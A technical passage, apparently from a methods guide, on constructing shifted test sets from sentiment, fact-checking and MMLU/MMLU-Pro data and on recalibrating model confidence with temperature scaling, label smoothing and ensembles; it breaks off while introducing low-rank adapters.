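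Minimally edited reviews separate a text's meaning from its topic and style. A person reverses the sentiment by changing as few words as possible, so "The plot drags and I nearly left" might become "The plot races and I nearly cheered". A second person should label the edited review without seeing the original, because the editor knows the intended label and may overlook a remaining complaint. Results are easiest to interpret when each original is scored together with its edited version, as with VitaminC. A classifier that relies only on the unchanged words gives both versions the same label and gets exactly half of them right, however accurate it is on the originals.

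### Shuffled words

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* also shuffled the words within each test example from the film reviews, the tweets and the 245 statements, to see whether confidence methods would reject text far from anything in training. It kept the original labels for the shuffled reviews and tweets, but labelled all the shuffled statements false because the prompt told the model to look for errors.

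Shuffled reviews can reasonably keep their original labels when single words carry most of the sentiment. The trained layer on Phi-3.5 still classified 82% of them correctly, compared with 59% of ordinary tweets.

The rule fails when word order matters. "Not bad, actually good" and "Not good, actually bad" contain the same four words, so shuffling can turn them into the same text with two different labels. No classifier can do better than 50% on that text, and the only calibrated confidence is 0.5. Unless people relabel the shuffled reviews, a tester cannot know how many have lost their meaning this way or tell an overconfident answer from a mislabelled case.

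The rule for statements is harder to defend. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" becomes something like "is Hydrogen number of 1 The atomic", which is ungrammatical but still refers to a fact. Other statements stay true in a different order, as when "Oslo and Bergen are cities" becomes "Bergen and Oslo are cities". In the shifted set, "false" means "contains an error of any kind", whereas in the original set it meant "contradicts the facts".

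A second problem is that every shuffled statement has the same label, so a program that always answers "false" scores 100%, and at a confidence of 1 it would also be perfectly calibrated. Prompted Mixtral got 98% on the shuffled statements, but it had also called three quarters of the ordinary ones false. The trained layer on Phi-3.5, which tended to answer "true", got 34%. These scores reflect each classifier's preferred answer more than its ability to judge facts.

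Shuffled sets are still useful for testing rejection. A system should not publish a verdict on scrambled words, so the share of cases it admits is informative even without labels. Accuracy and ECE on these sets deserve much less weight.

### Checks before using a constructed set

The examples above suggest four checks. The first is of the labels, because label errors affect every measure. The tester writes down what each label means in the source and in the target, then has at least two people label a sample of target cases without seeing the intended answers. Masked numbers and shuffled statements would probably fail this check. Agreement of 94%, as for FEVER's symmetric set, is enough to detect a 28-point loss but not to compare two methods that differ by 3 points. If a label such as "disputed" appears in only the source or only the target, the tester should report results for the shared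 labels separately.

Class balance is easy to check and often different. The simplest correction is to report accuracy for each true class and combine the figures using the proportions expected in use:

accuracy = Σ_y P(y) · accuracy on class y

Prompted Phi-3.5 got 76% of the balanced tweets right, with 53% accuracy on positive tweets and 100% on negative ones. At those class accuracies, it would get 91% if a fifth of the tweets were positive and 62% if four fifths were. Average confidence also depends on the class proportions, so the tester needs to weight the examples to match the new proportions before computing the ECE. To study label shift, it is cleaner to take the source test set and change only its class proportions.

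The third check is whether the model could have seen the text in training. FEVER, VitaminC, the film reviews and the tweets have been public for years, so a language model may have seen them, with or without their labels. The loss from the shift looks too large if the model has seen only the source set, and too small if it has seen the target set. For fact checking with evidence, one test is to remove the evidence and measure accuracy on the claim alone. A high score can come from memory or from clues in the wording. To separate the two, Schuster and colleagues compared word representations that carry some world knowledge with random ones. With claims alone, accuracy was 57.3% with the knowledge and 54.1% without it, so most of the advantage over guessing came from wording. For a current model, claims about events after its training date make a stricter test. Shuffling the words also offers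 some protection, since the model is unlikely to have seen them in that order, but it has the problems described above.

Last, the shift may be larger than any that deployment would bring. One FEVER test set consists of 186 claims that researchers paraphrased to include words known to mislead fact checkers. A FEVER-trained ALBERT model got 3% of them right, and a larger version got 33%. Such a set can expose a weakness, but it does not predict how often the classifier will fail in ordinary use. If a share m of the incoming claims resembles the shifted set and the rest resemble the source, then

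expected accuracy = (1 − m) · source accuracy + m · shifted accuracy

For BERT, with 86.2% on FEVER and 58.3% on the symmetric pairs, a share of 10% gives 83.4%.

Testing several degrees of shift is more informative than testing a single extreme one. Aarnes and Setty sorted their edited claims by how far the new number was from the old. Training on edited claims improved accuracy by 7.5 points when the number had changed by less than 10%, but by only 2.9 points when it had more than doubled or changed by a similar amount. The small changes are harder to spot and probably closer to the errors in real claims. For memory-based statements, a tester can similarly start with new topics in the same templates, then move to more plausible falsehoods, and then to sentences written by a model.

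Unlabelled texts from the intended use help the tester decide which of these steps is realistic. The tester trains one small classifier to distinguish source texts from the constructed target texts, and another to distinguish source texts from the real ones. If the first is right 99% of the time and the second 70%, the constructed shift is probably too large. This comparison is a rough guide, because a harmless difference in formatting can make two sets easy to distinguish. It also cannot detect concept shift, so someone still has to label a few hundred of the real texts.

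## Building shifted test sets from MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Some shifts are easier to build from multiple-choice questions than from fact checking or sentiment data. Each question already has a marked answer, so a tester can change the subject, the difficulty or the number of options without labelling new text. But lucky guesses and mistakes in the answer key also affect the results, and how often each occurs can differ between the source and target data.

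### The two benchmarks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions that students collected from free online sources. Many are practice questions for exams. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has at least 100 test questions and five worked examples for use in prompts. Another 1,540 questions form a validation set. The largest GPT-3 model got 44% of questions right, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 90%.

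MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 broader subjects. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, built it in four steps:

1. They gave 13,937 MMLU questions to eight small language models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and dropped the 5,886 that more than four of the models got right.
2. They added problems from a science website and two collections of harder problems, TheoremQA and SciBench. For the problems that had no options, GPT-4-Turbo wrote three wrong ones.
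3. GPT-4-Turbo wrote six more wrong options for each question.
4. Experts removed faulty questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged "wrong" options that might be correct, and experts removed those that were.

After the last step, 83% of the questions had ten options, and the average was 9.47. MMLU supplied 57% of the final questions, but the share varies by subject. All the law, history, philosophy and health questions come from MMLU, while 93% of the engineering questions come from the science website. Engineering and law questions therefore differ in source as well as topic.

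Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on both benchmarks in 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |

These models are now old. In 2025, Tao and colleagues still chose MMLU-Pro for their 80-model comparison because it was harder than older benchmarks and models were further from a perfect score on it. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger, so they will probably make few real errors on either benchmark.

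### Some subjects as source, others as target

The simplest shift uses MMLU alone. The tester fits a confidence adjustment on some subjects and measures calibration on the others, keeping the prompt and number of options fixed. This split can also test conformal prediction, whose guarantee assumes that calibration and test questions come from the same distribution.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's calibration varied widely between subjects. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 points. Adding worked examples reduced the largest gap to 14 points and raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects from 0.63 to 0.81. The size of a subject shift therefore also depends on the prompt.

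*Thermometer* (2024) measured what the change of subject costs. It held out each of the 57 subjects in turn and adjusted the token probabilities of Llama-2-Chat 7B by temperature scaling. The average ECE was

- 0.260 without adjustment;
- 0.119 with a temperature fitted on the other 56 subjects;
- 0.062 with a temperature fitted on labelled questions from the held-out subject.

The temperature from other subjects removed most of the error, but left almost twice as much as one fitted on the subject itself. The true difference may be larger, because much of the 0.062 could be chance. MMLU has about 246 test questions per subject. If the scores fall evenly into five bins and accuracy is near 50%, a perfectly calibrated model would still show an ECE of about

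0.8 × √(0.25 / 49) = 0.06

Holding out one subject at a time also produces a mild shift, because many subjects overlap. If Professional Psychology is the target, High School Psychology is still in the source. The tester can instead hold out whole areas, for example by calibrating on the humanities and testing on science and mathematics. The tester can also hold out a level of difficulty by calibrating on high school biology, chemistry and physics and testing on the college versions, which keeps the topics similar but makes the questions harder.

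A model can look well calibrated on a subject while being overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied Qwen3-8B on both benchmarks. After they adjusted its confidence by topic, computer security answers with confidence scores between 0.7 and 0.8 had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

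The sample is small, with just 53 answers in the second group. Still, the same pattern appeared in six MMLU topics examined more closely. At high scores, the model was overconfident when its reasoning expressed uncertainty and underconfident when it did not. A new subject may therefore do little harm to calibration if the model's reasoning expresses uncertainty about as often as before, and more harm if it does so much more often. The tester can measure this rate in the source and target sets without knowing the right answers.

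Refusals can also be mistaken for a subject shift. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, notes that GPT-4o occasionally refused to answer social science and humanities questions, and counted the refusals as wrong answers. It is better to report refusals separately, as with unreadable answers.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

Calibrating on MMLU and testing on MMLU-Pro produces a larger shift because MMLU-Pro has harder questions, a different mix of subjects, and more answer options for most questions.

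Fedorova and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.233 for Qwen3-8B's unadjusted confidence on MMLU and 0.359 on MMLU-Pro. They also replaced each confidence score with the accuracy of its bin, using labelled questions from the same benchmark, which lowered the Brier scores to 0.137 and 0.184. The correction therefore removed 0.096 on MMLU and 0.175 on MMLU-Pro. By this estimate, loss of calibration accounts for 0.079 of the total rise of 0.126, and the remaining 0.047 comes from the confidence score separating right from wrong answers less well on MMLU-Pro.

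The size of the shift also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. In the table above, GPT-4o's accuracy falls 34 points from MMLU to MMLU-Pro when it answers directly, but only 16 when it reasons first. If its average confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence would grow by the same number of points. If the model reasons on one benchmark and answers directly on the other, the comparison mixes the effect of the prompt with that of the questions.

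MMLU-Pro takes 6,810 of its questions from MMLU, so the source set may also contain them, with fewer answer options. This overlap matters little for temperature scaling, which fits a single number, but it unfairly favors any method that compares new questions with stored ones. The tester should remove every source question that also appears in the target set.

The filter in the first step causes a less obvious problem, because it selected questions by whether models got them right. For example, a model similar to the eight in the filter might give 100 questions a confidence of 0.8 and get 80 right. If the filter drops half of those 80 and a tenth of the other 20, the model is right on 40 of the remaining 58. Its accuracy is now 69%, so a model that was calibrated has become 11 points overconfident. The drop in accuracy is real on the filtered questions, but few deployments would select questions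 this way. The effect should be weaker for current models, whose errors probably have less in common with those of Llama-2-7B.

Testing adjustments in both directions between two datasets is worthwhile, because one direction alone can give a misleading idea of how well they transfer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted adjustments to confidence expressed in hedging words, using MMLU and two other question sets. An adjustment fitted on TruthfulQA reduced the error on MMLU by 0.073, almost as much as one fitted on MMLU itself (0.079). But the MMLU adjustment reduced the error on TruthfulQA by only 0.045, compared with 0.146 for the one fitted on TruthfulQA.

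### Four options in both sets

Schmaltz used a subset of 5,413 four-option questions from MMLU-Pro to change the difficulty without changing the format. The calibration data came almost entirely from MMLU's training and validation questions. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65% on the subset, compared with 83% on MMLU. Its answers with a probability of at least 0.95 were right 87% of the time on the subset, compared with 92% on MMLU.

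The way a tester reduces questions to four options can affect their difficulty. Only 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, about 2,000, have fewer than ten options, so most of the 5,413 questions must originally have had more than four. Keeping the right answer and three randomly chosen wrong options is easy to reproduce, but those three may be easier to reject than the ones left out.

For questions that came from MMLU, the tester can instead restore the original four options and build three sets:

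| Set | Questions | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | MMLU questions that the filter dropped | 4 |
| Hard, original format | MMLU questions that are also in MMLU-Pro | 4 |
| Hard, extended format | the same questions, as they appear in MMLU-Pro | up to 10 |

A loss of calibration between the first two sets comes from difficulty and the filter's selection, while a loss between the last two comes from the extra options. The two hard sets should use MMLU-Pro's answer key, which experts reviewed. The experts did not review the questions the filter dropped, so the tester needs to check the easy set's key separately. The last two sets contain the same questions, so they suit a paired bootstrap.

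### Reordering, adding and replacing options

Reordering the options does not change the right answer or the difficulty, so a model's confidence in a given answer should stay the same. *Thermometer* reports indirect evidence that it changes. One of the paper's comparison methods averages Llama-2-Chat's probabilities over different orders of the options, which lowered the average ECE on MMLU from 0.260 to 0.196. Averaging would have had no effect if the probabilities did not depend on the order.

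Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, but ten can be arranged in more than 3.6 million. Rotating the options takes fewer runs to test the effect of their order, since ten rotations put each of ten options at each letter once. Confidence must be recorded for the text of the answer, not its letter. A model might give the right answer a probability of 0.90 when it is option A and 0.50 when it is B, C or D. The average over the four rotations is 0.60, but a test with a single order would record 0.90 or 0.50. Questions with options that refer to other options by letter, such as "both A and B", need to be rewritten or left out.

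Reordering the answer options can also produce a clean label shift, because the answer letters are the classes in a multiple-choice test. The tester only has to move the right answer to A in, say, 70% of the questions.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) makes MMLU-Pro questions gradually harder by adding plausible wrong options in several rounds. The paper uses the resulting dataset, MMLU-Robust, to study how a model's internal values change as questions get harder, but the same series of questions would also work for a calibration test.

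The result will depend partly on the type of confidence score. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.70 and the three wrong options 0.10 each. If six more options are as attractive as the first three, and the relative probabilities of the old ones stay the same, the probability of the right answer becomes

0.70 / (0.70 + 9 × 0.10) = 0.44

Token probability therefore falls automatically when plausible options are added. A stated confidence does not, and could stay at 0.9. Whether either is well calibrated depends on how much accuracy changes. If the model can easily reject all six new options, accuracy will barely change and the lower token probability will be underconfident.

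Another approach is to replace the right option with "none of the above". A model can then no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer, because it has to reject every other option. If the tester did this to every question, a program that always picked "none of the above" would score 100%. The phrase should therefore appear in every question but be right only as often as any other option, in 25% of four-option questions and 10% of ten-option ones. In the remaining questions, it replaces a wrong option.

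This change makes errors in the answer key more harmful. If the key is wrong, the tester deletes a wrong option and leaves the correct one in the list, so a model that picks it is marked wrong. The same happens if a question has two correct options. Only questions that someone has checked are suitable for this test.

### Rewording the questions

A tester can reword either the instructions around a question or the question itself. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that accuracy typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU, and by up to 11 points for one model. On MMLU-Pro it varied by about 2 points, and by 3.7 at most. Accuracy differences of this size between the source and target sets may therefore come from the prompt alone.

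*Thermometer* computed confidence by averaging Llama-2-Chat's probabilities over randomly altered prompts. This lowered the ECE only from 0.260 to 0.242, a much smaller change than averaging over option orders produced. Xia and colleagues found that wording can matter much more for two other scores, stated confidence and P(True).

Rewording the question itself needs more care, because a small edit can change the right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues asked GPT-3 how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain, and it answered 23 with 97.5% confidence. The right answer is 46, but 23 would have been right if the question had asked for pairs. A paraphrase that added or dropped the word "pairs" would make the answer key wrong. Numbers, units, negations and words such as "all" or "except" should stay as they are, and the reworded questions need the same label check as edited reviews.

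The two versions of the chromosome question can also serve as a contrasting pair, like the pairs from Wikipedia revisions. A model that answers 23 to both with the same high confidence has missed the difference that changes the answer.

### Guessing with four or ten options

Random guessing scores 25% with four options and 10% with ten. This affects calibration errors even when the model's knowledge and its confidence are the same in both sets. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses evenly among k options on the rest, then

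accuracy = K + (1 − K) / k

With K = 0.6, accuracy is 0.70 with four options and 0.64 with ten. If the model's confidence is always 0.9, its ECE is 0.20 with four options and 0.26 with ten. This six-point difference could be mistaken for an effect of distribution shift, but it comes only from the number of options. In the extreme case, a model that guesses at random with a confidence of 1 has an ECE of 0.75 with four options and 0.90 with ten.

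When Wang and colleagues' scoring script cannot find an answer letter in a response, it picks an option at random. This adds only a little accuracy, but it spoils a calibration test because the random letter is unrelated to the confidence the model expressed. It is better to count these responses separately, too.

### Wrong answer keys

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, producing a set of 5,700 annotated questions called MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are flawed. A question counts as flawed if it is unclear, has badly written options, has no correct option or more than one, or has the wrong option marked as correct. The rate of wrong answer keys alone is therefore lower than 6.49%.

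Error rates vary widely by subject. In Virology, 57% of the questions had a flaw and about a third had a wrong answer key. More than 20% were flawed in Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry. The experts did not always agree about what counts as a flaw. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 1.0 for Formal Logic but 0.64 for Human Sexuality.

If a share f of the questions is flawed, and a model agrees with the key on a share a of the sound questions and a share g of the flawed ones, then

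measured accuracy = (1 − f) · a + f · g

In Virology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all questions and 91% on the sound ones. With f = 0.57, this implies that g was a little over a third. If the model's confidence had averaged 0.91, it would have matched the model's accuracy on sound questions but looked 31 points too high on the full set. Someone who calibrated on other subjects and tested on Virology might mistake this gap for the effect of a severe distribution shift.

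The effect is smaller over the whole benchmark. With f = 0.0649, g = ⅓ and a = 0.95, measured accuracy is 0.91, so a model whose confidence is 0.95 on every question looks 4 points overconfident. That is as large as many differences between calibration methods.

The filter for MMLU-Pro probably raised the share of flawed questions before reviewers reduced it. Small models seldom pick the keyed answer when the key is wrong, so the filter, which dropped "easy" questions, would have removed few of the flawed ones. If it removed none, their share would have risen from 6.5% to 11%. In the material from MMLU, the reviewers then found 350 wrong answers and 385 unsuitable questions, together about 9% of the 8,051 questions left after filtering. They also found 1,953 options that were marked wrong but were correct. They must have missed some errors of each kind.

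Schmaltz found several errors in the answer key for the Computer Science questions of the four-option subset. On five questions, a confidence method fitted mainly on MMLU had accepted GPT-4o's answer at a threshold of 0.95 although the key marked it wrong. GPT-4o was right and the key was wrong on the four with the highest confidence, and the fifth was arguably ambiguous. Wang and colleagues attributed only 2% of a random sample of 120 GPT-4o errors to the key. Confident errors are thus much more likely than other errors to be mistakes in the key, and they also count most in a test of overconfidence.

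Gema and colleagues marked the flawed questions but did not replace the answer keys, so the simplest way to use MMLU-Redux is to drop those questions. The tester should drop them from both the source and target sets, because cleaning only one would create a difference between them.

### Questions seen in training

MMLU has been public since 2020, so a model may have memorised some of its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues found no sign of this in GPT-3. If it had memorised the exact questions, their wording should have been more predictable to it in subjects where it scored well, but the correlation was negative (−0.43 without worked examples). They also noted that most of their sources kept questions and answers on separate pages, a protection that ended when MMLU published the two together.

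Later models show evidence of memorisation. Gema and colleagues found that in Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones, whereas a model that works out its own answers should usually disagree with a wrong answer key.

This suggests checking for memorisation by counting how often a model's answer matches a wrong key. If a model gets 90% of sound four-option questions right and spreads its errors evenly, it should match a wrong key about 0.10 / 3, or 3%, of the time. On 100 questions with wrong keys, that is about three matches, and 30 would be a strong sign of memorisation. The expected number is somewhat higher in practice, because some wrong keys reflect common misunderstandings that a model can learn from other sources.

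Memorisation raises both accuracy and confidence, but not necessarily by the same amount. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trained Llama3-8B further on science questions, some of which it could already answer. On known material, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. Average confidence ended above 85% even for wrong answers. On new material, accuracy and confidence rose together. The study did not concern leaked test questions, so this evidence is indirect, but it shows that repeated training on familiar answers can leave a model overconfident in general.

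A leak also distorts adjustments fitted on the source. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 95% of the questions that were in its training data and 75% of the others. If half of the source questions were in the training data, its accuracy on the source is 85%, and the best adjustment lowers 0.95 to 0.85. On a target of questions that were not in the training data, the adjusted confidence is 10 points too high, even if the subject, difficulty and format are the same. As in fact checking, the safest target is material written after the model's training data ends. Reordered or reworded questions help less, because training on the originals may still help the model answer them.

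### When few errors are left

As models improve, their real errors become rare while the flawed questions stay in the test. The table shows errors per 10,000 questions using the figures above, with 6.49% of questions flawed and a model that agrees with the answer key on a third of them.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Measured accuracy | Errors on sound questions | Errors on flawed questions | Share of errors on flawed questions |
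|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 1,870 | 433 | 19% |
| 90% | 86% | 935 | 433 | 32% |
| 95% | 91% | 468 | 433 | 48% |
| 98% | 94% | 187 | 433 | 70% |
| 99% | 95% | 94 | 433 | 82% |

For a model with 98% accuracy on sound questions, a test of calibration on MMLU is largely a test of whether its confidence predicts mistakes in the key. AUROC suffers most. Suppose the score separates real errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.90, but the model is as confident on flawed questions as on the ones it gets right. Those cases contribute an AUROC of 0.5, so the measured value is

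0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.62

A good confidence score would look little better than guessing. A weaker model with 80% accuracy, whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, would score 0.82, so its confidence would wrongly appear better.

Splitting by subject also leaves small samples. A subject with 100 test questions and a measured accuracy of 94% has six errors, of which perhaps two are real. Two errors are too few to estimate how accuracy varies with confidence, and another sample could easily contain no real errors. Pooling subjects gives more errors but hides the differences between subjects that the split is meant to show.

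Because there are few errors, checking them takes little work. At 94% measured accuracy, an expert has to review about 620 disagreements with the key per 10,000 questions, without knowing which answer came from the model and which from the key. But reviewing disagreements alone can only raise the measured accuracy, because it never catches an answer that matches a wrong key. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the answers marked right. The share of mistakes in that sample can be used to estimate how many wrong answers are still marked right.

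## Recalibrating with labelled source data only

Developers often have labelled examples from the source but none from the target. The target data may not exist yet, or nobody has had time to label it. Developers can still use the source labels to rescale confidence after training, or train the classifier in a way that keeps its confidence down. Afrin and Shihab's proof rules out any general guarantee for the target, so only tests can show whether these methods help there.

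### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling fits a curve to the raw score s of a two-class classifier:

P(positive | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

The developer chooses the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Changing a stretches or shrinks the scores, and changing b moves them all towards one class. Since b reflects the class proportions of the source, it will be wrong if those proportions change.

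Temperature scaling works for any number of labels and has only one number to fit. It divides every logit by T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The best T minimises the log loss of the correct labels over the n examples in the calibration set:

loss(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(correct label of example i)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The top label stays the same, so accuracy does too. With two labels, the order of the answers by confidence also stays the same, so AUROC cannot improve.

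For two labels, let gᵢ be the gap between the logits for answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Σᵢ gᵢ · (yᵢ − confidenceᵢ) = 0

The fitted temperature therefore makes confidence match accuracy on average over the source, with more weight on answers that have large gaps.

Suppose a fact checker has a gap of 3 on every claim, which gives a confidence of 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. If it is right on 88% of the source claims, the fitted temperature is

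T = 3 / ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.51

and the adjusted confidence is 0.88. On a target where it is right 70% of the time, the temperature would need to be 3 / ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 3.54. Without target labels the developer keeps 1.51, so the checker reports 0.88 and is right 70% of the time.

The adjustment reduced overconfidence on the target from 25 points to 18. But it lowered confidence in every answer by the same 7 points, in both the source and the target. On an easier target with 97% accuracy, it would have increased underconfidence from 2 points to 9.

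A lower ECE on the target is therefore weak evidence that a method handles the shift. If a classifier is overconfident on the target, almost anything that moderately lowers its confidence will also lower its ECE. The evidence is stronger if average confidence falls about as much as accuracy from source to target. Many studies do not report average confidence, but readers can estimate it roughly from accuracy and ECE.

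### When a source temperature carries over

The best-known early test is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which fitted temperatures on ordinary images and tested them on 80 distorted versions, made from 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images. The ECE rose considerably as the distortion grew, but temperature scaling was still clearly better than no adjustment.

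Temperature scaling worsened the Brier score under shift in a test on advertising data. The task was to predict clicks, and Ovadia and colleagues created the shift by replacing some of the categories in each example with random ones. Temperature scaling can worsen the score when a network is underconfident on the source data, because the fitted temperature is then below 1 and raises confidence on all inputs.

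Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, ran a similar test on text with BERT and its successor RoBERTa. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on a second one for the same task:

- SNLI to MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to fact checking with evidence.
- Quora to Twitter, where it decides whether two texts mean the same.
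- SWAG to HellaSWAG, where it picks the most plausible of four continuations. The HellaSWAG options exploit known weaknesses of such models.

They fitted the temperature on half of the source development set and tested on the other half. The table shows the ECE on the source and then on the target, averaged over five training runs. The last column is for label smoothing, a change to training that the next part explains.

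| Model and datasets | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI to MNLI | 0.025 / 0.070 | 0.011 / 0.036 | 0.071 / 0.037 |
| BERT, Quora to Twitter | 0.027 / 0.085 | 0.010 / 0.072 | 0.063 / 0.063 |
| BERT, SWAG to HellaSWAG | 0.025 / 0.126 | 0.009 / 0.128 | 0.100 / 0.057 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI to MNLI | 0.019 / 0.036 | 0.008 / 0.015 | 0.064 / 0.045 |
| RoBERTa, Quora to Twitter | 0.023 / 0.096 | 0.009 / 0.079 | 0.061 / 0.089 |
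| RoBERTa, SWAG to HellaSWAG | 0.018 / 0.119 | 0.008 / 0.112 | 0.088 / 0.021 |

Temperature scaling halved the calibration error on MNLI, reduced it a little on Twitter and barely changed it on HellaSWAG. It helped more when the source and target datasets needed similar temperatures. For BERT, the best temperatures were 1.20 on SNLI (source) and 1.41 on MNLI (target). They were further apart for Quora (1.34) and Twitter (2.91), and for SWAG (0.99) and HellaSWAG (3.61).

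Even if a developer knows how much accuracy a model has lost under shift, they can't infer the right temperature from it. Desai and Durrett suggest that the temperature needed may grow with the degree of shift, but their results don't quite fit this if lost accuracy measures the degree of shift. BERT lost 17 points of accuracy on MNLI and needed little extra softening, presumably because its confidence had already fallen with its accuracy. On Twitter it lost only 3 points, yet the temperature it needed more than doubled.

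Recalibration worked better in the subject tests on MMLU. A temperature fitted on the other subjects removed more than half of Llama-2-Chat's calibration error, probably because the model was badly overconfident on nearly every subject. Some newer methods predict a separate temperature for each task or domain, but they need information about the target, so the next section covers them.

### Label smoothing

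Ordinary training rewards a classifier for putting all its probability on the labelled answer. Label smoothing changes the training target so that, with K labels, the right one gets 1 − α and each of the others gets α / (K − 1). Desai and Durrett used α = 0.1, so with three labels the target changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

With label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the right label's logit exceeds each other label's by ln(0.9 / 0.05) = 2.89. Penalising larger gaps might help under shift, because very large gaps produce near-certain answers on unfamiliar inputs. However, a classifier trained to report at most 0.9 will be underconfident if it is right 98% of the time.

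In the table above, smoothing always raised the source error, by 4 to 8 points. It lowered the target error in five of the six cases, most of all for RoBERTa on HellaSWAG, from 0.119 to 0.021. On the target, smoothing did better than temperature scaling alone in three cases and worse in the other three, so its advantage is mostly limited to the most severe shift.

Much of this looks like a general cut in confidence. If RoBERTa was slightly overconfident on SWAG before smoothing and underconfident afterwards, its average confidence there fell by about 10 points. The same drop on HellaSWAG would lower the target error from 0.119 to about 0.01, close to the measured 0.021. For MNLI, the same calculation predicts an underconfidence of 0.047, and the measured error was 0.045. The calculation fits badly on Twitter, so smoothing must have changed more than the overall level of confidence there.

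Fitting a temperature afterwards should have corrected the smoothed models' underconfidence on the source data, but it increased their calibration error on that data in all six cases. Desai and Durrett report this without explaining it.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models, usually copies of one network trained from different random starting points:

P(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ Pₘ(y | x)

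Training on the source labels makes the models agree on inputs like those in the training data. On other inputs they may disagree, which makes their average probability less extreme. For example, three fact checkers might each give "true" a probability of 0.95 on a familiar claim. On an unfamiliar one, two might give 0.95 and the third 0.05, for an average of 0.65. Each model is as confident as before, so a single temperature fitted to one of them could not produce this drop. But if all three have learned that "did not" means "refuted", they will make the same mistake and remain confident.

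Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks against temperature scaling and several Bayesian methods. On strongly distorted images, the ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion, so size alone does not explain the benefit. One Bayesian method beat the ensembles on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems, so results on such a simple task are a poor guide to other tasks.

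They also trained a small text classifier on ten newsgroups and tested it on posts from ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the new posts, while temperature scaling barely changed how uncertain the classifier was. None of the available labels was right for those posts, so the result concerns rejecting unfamiliar inputs rather than calibration as such. The classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network, and had no large-scale pre-training.

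In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or a change from photographs to drawings. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both source and target data, whichever adjustment the researchers used. Models fine-tuned from large pre-trained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch.

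Their advice depends on whether the developer uses one model or several. For a single model, they recommend adding unrelated images to the calibration set, about one for every ten real calibration examples. They used photographs of textures, even for mammograms. This lowered the target error on all eight tasks but often raised the source error. Temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifts. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so the textures can help only by changing that number, which means lowering confidence on every input.

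Roschewitz and colleagues advise against using the unrelated images to calibrate an ensemble, because they often made its calibration worse. Averaging the members already lowers confidence, so lowering it further may make the ensemble too underconfident. They recommend fitting a temperature to each member before averaging. This gave better results on the target than fitting one temperature to the whole ensemble, but often worse results on the source. The likely reason is that averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble slightly underconfident, which hurts on the source but helps on a harder target.

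Without later adjustment, models trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions had the lowest target ECE on seven of the eight tasks. After an adjustment such as temperature scaling, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training. Nobody has run a comparison this broad on text.

### Bayesian low-rank adapters

Training ten copies of a large language model is too expensive for most developers. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning cheaper. It leaves the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

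W = W₀ + BA

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, 0.4% as many as W₀.

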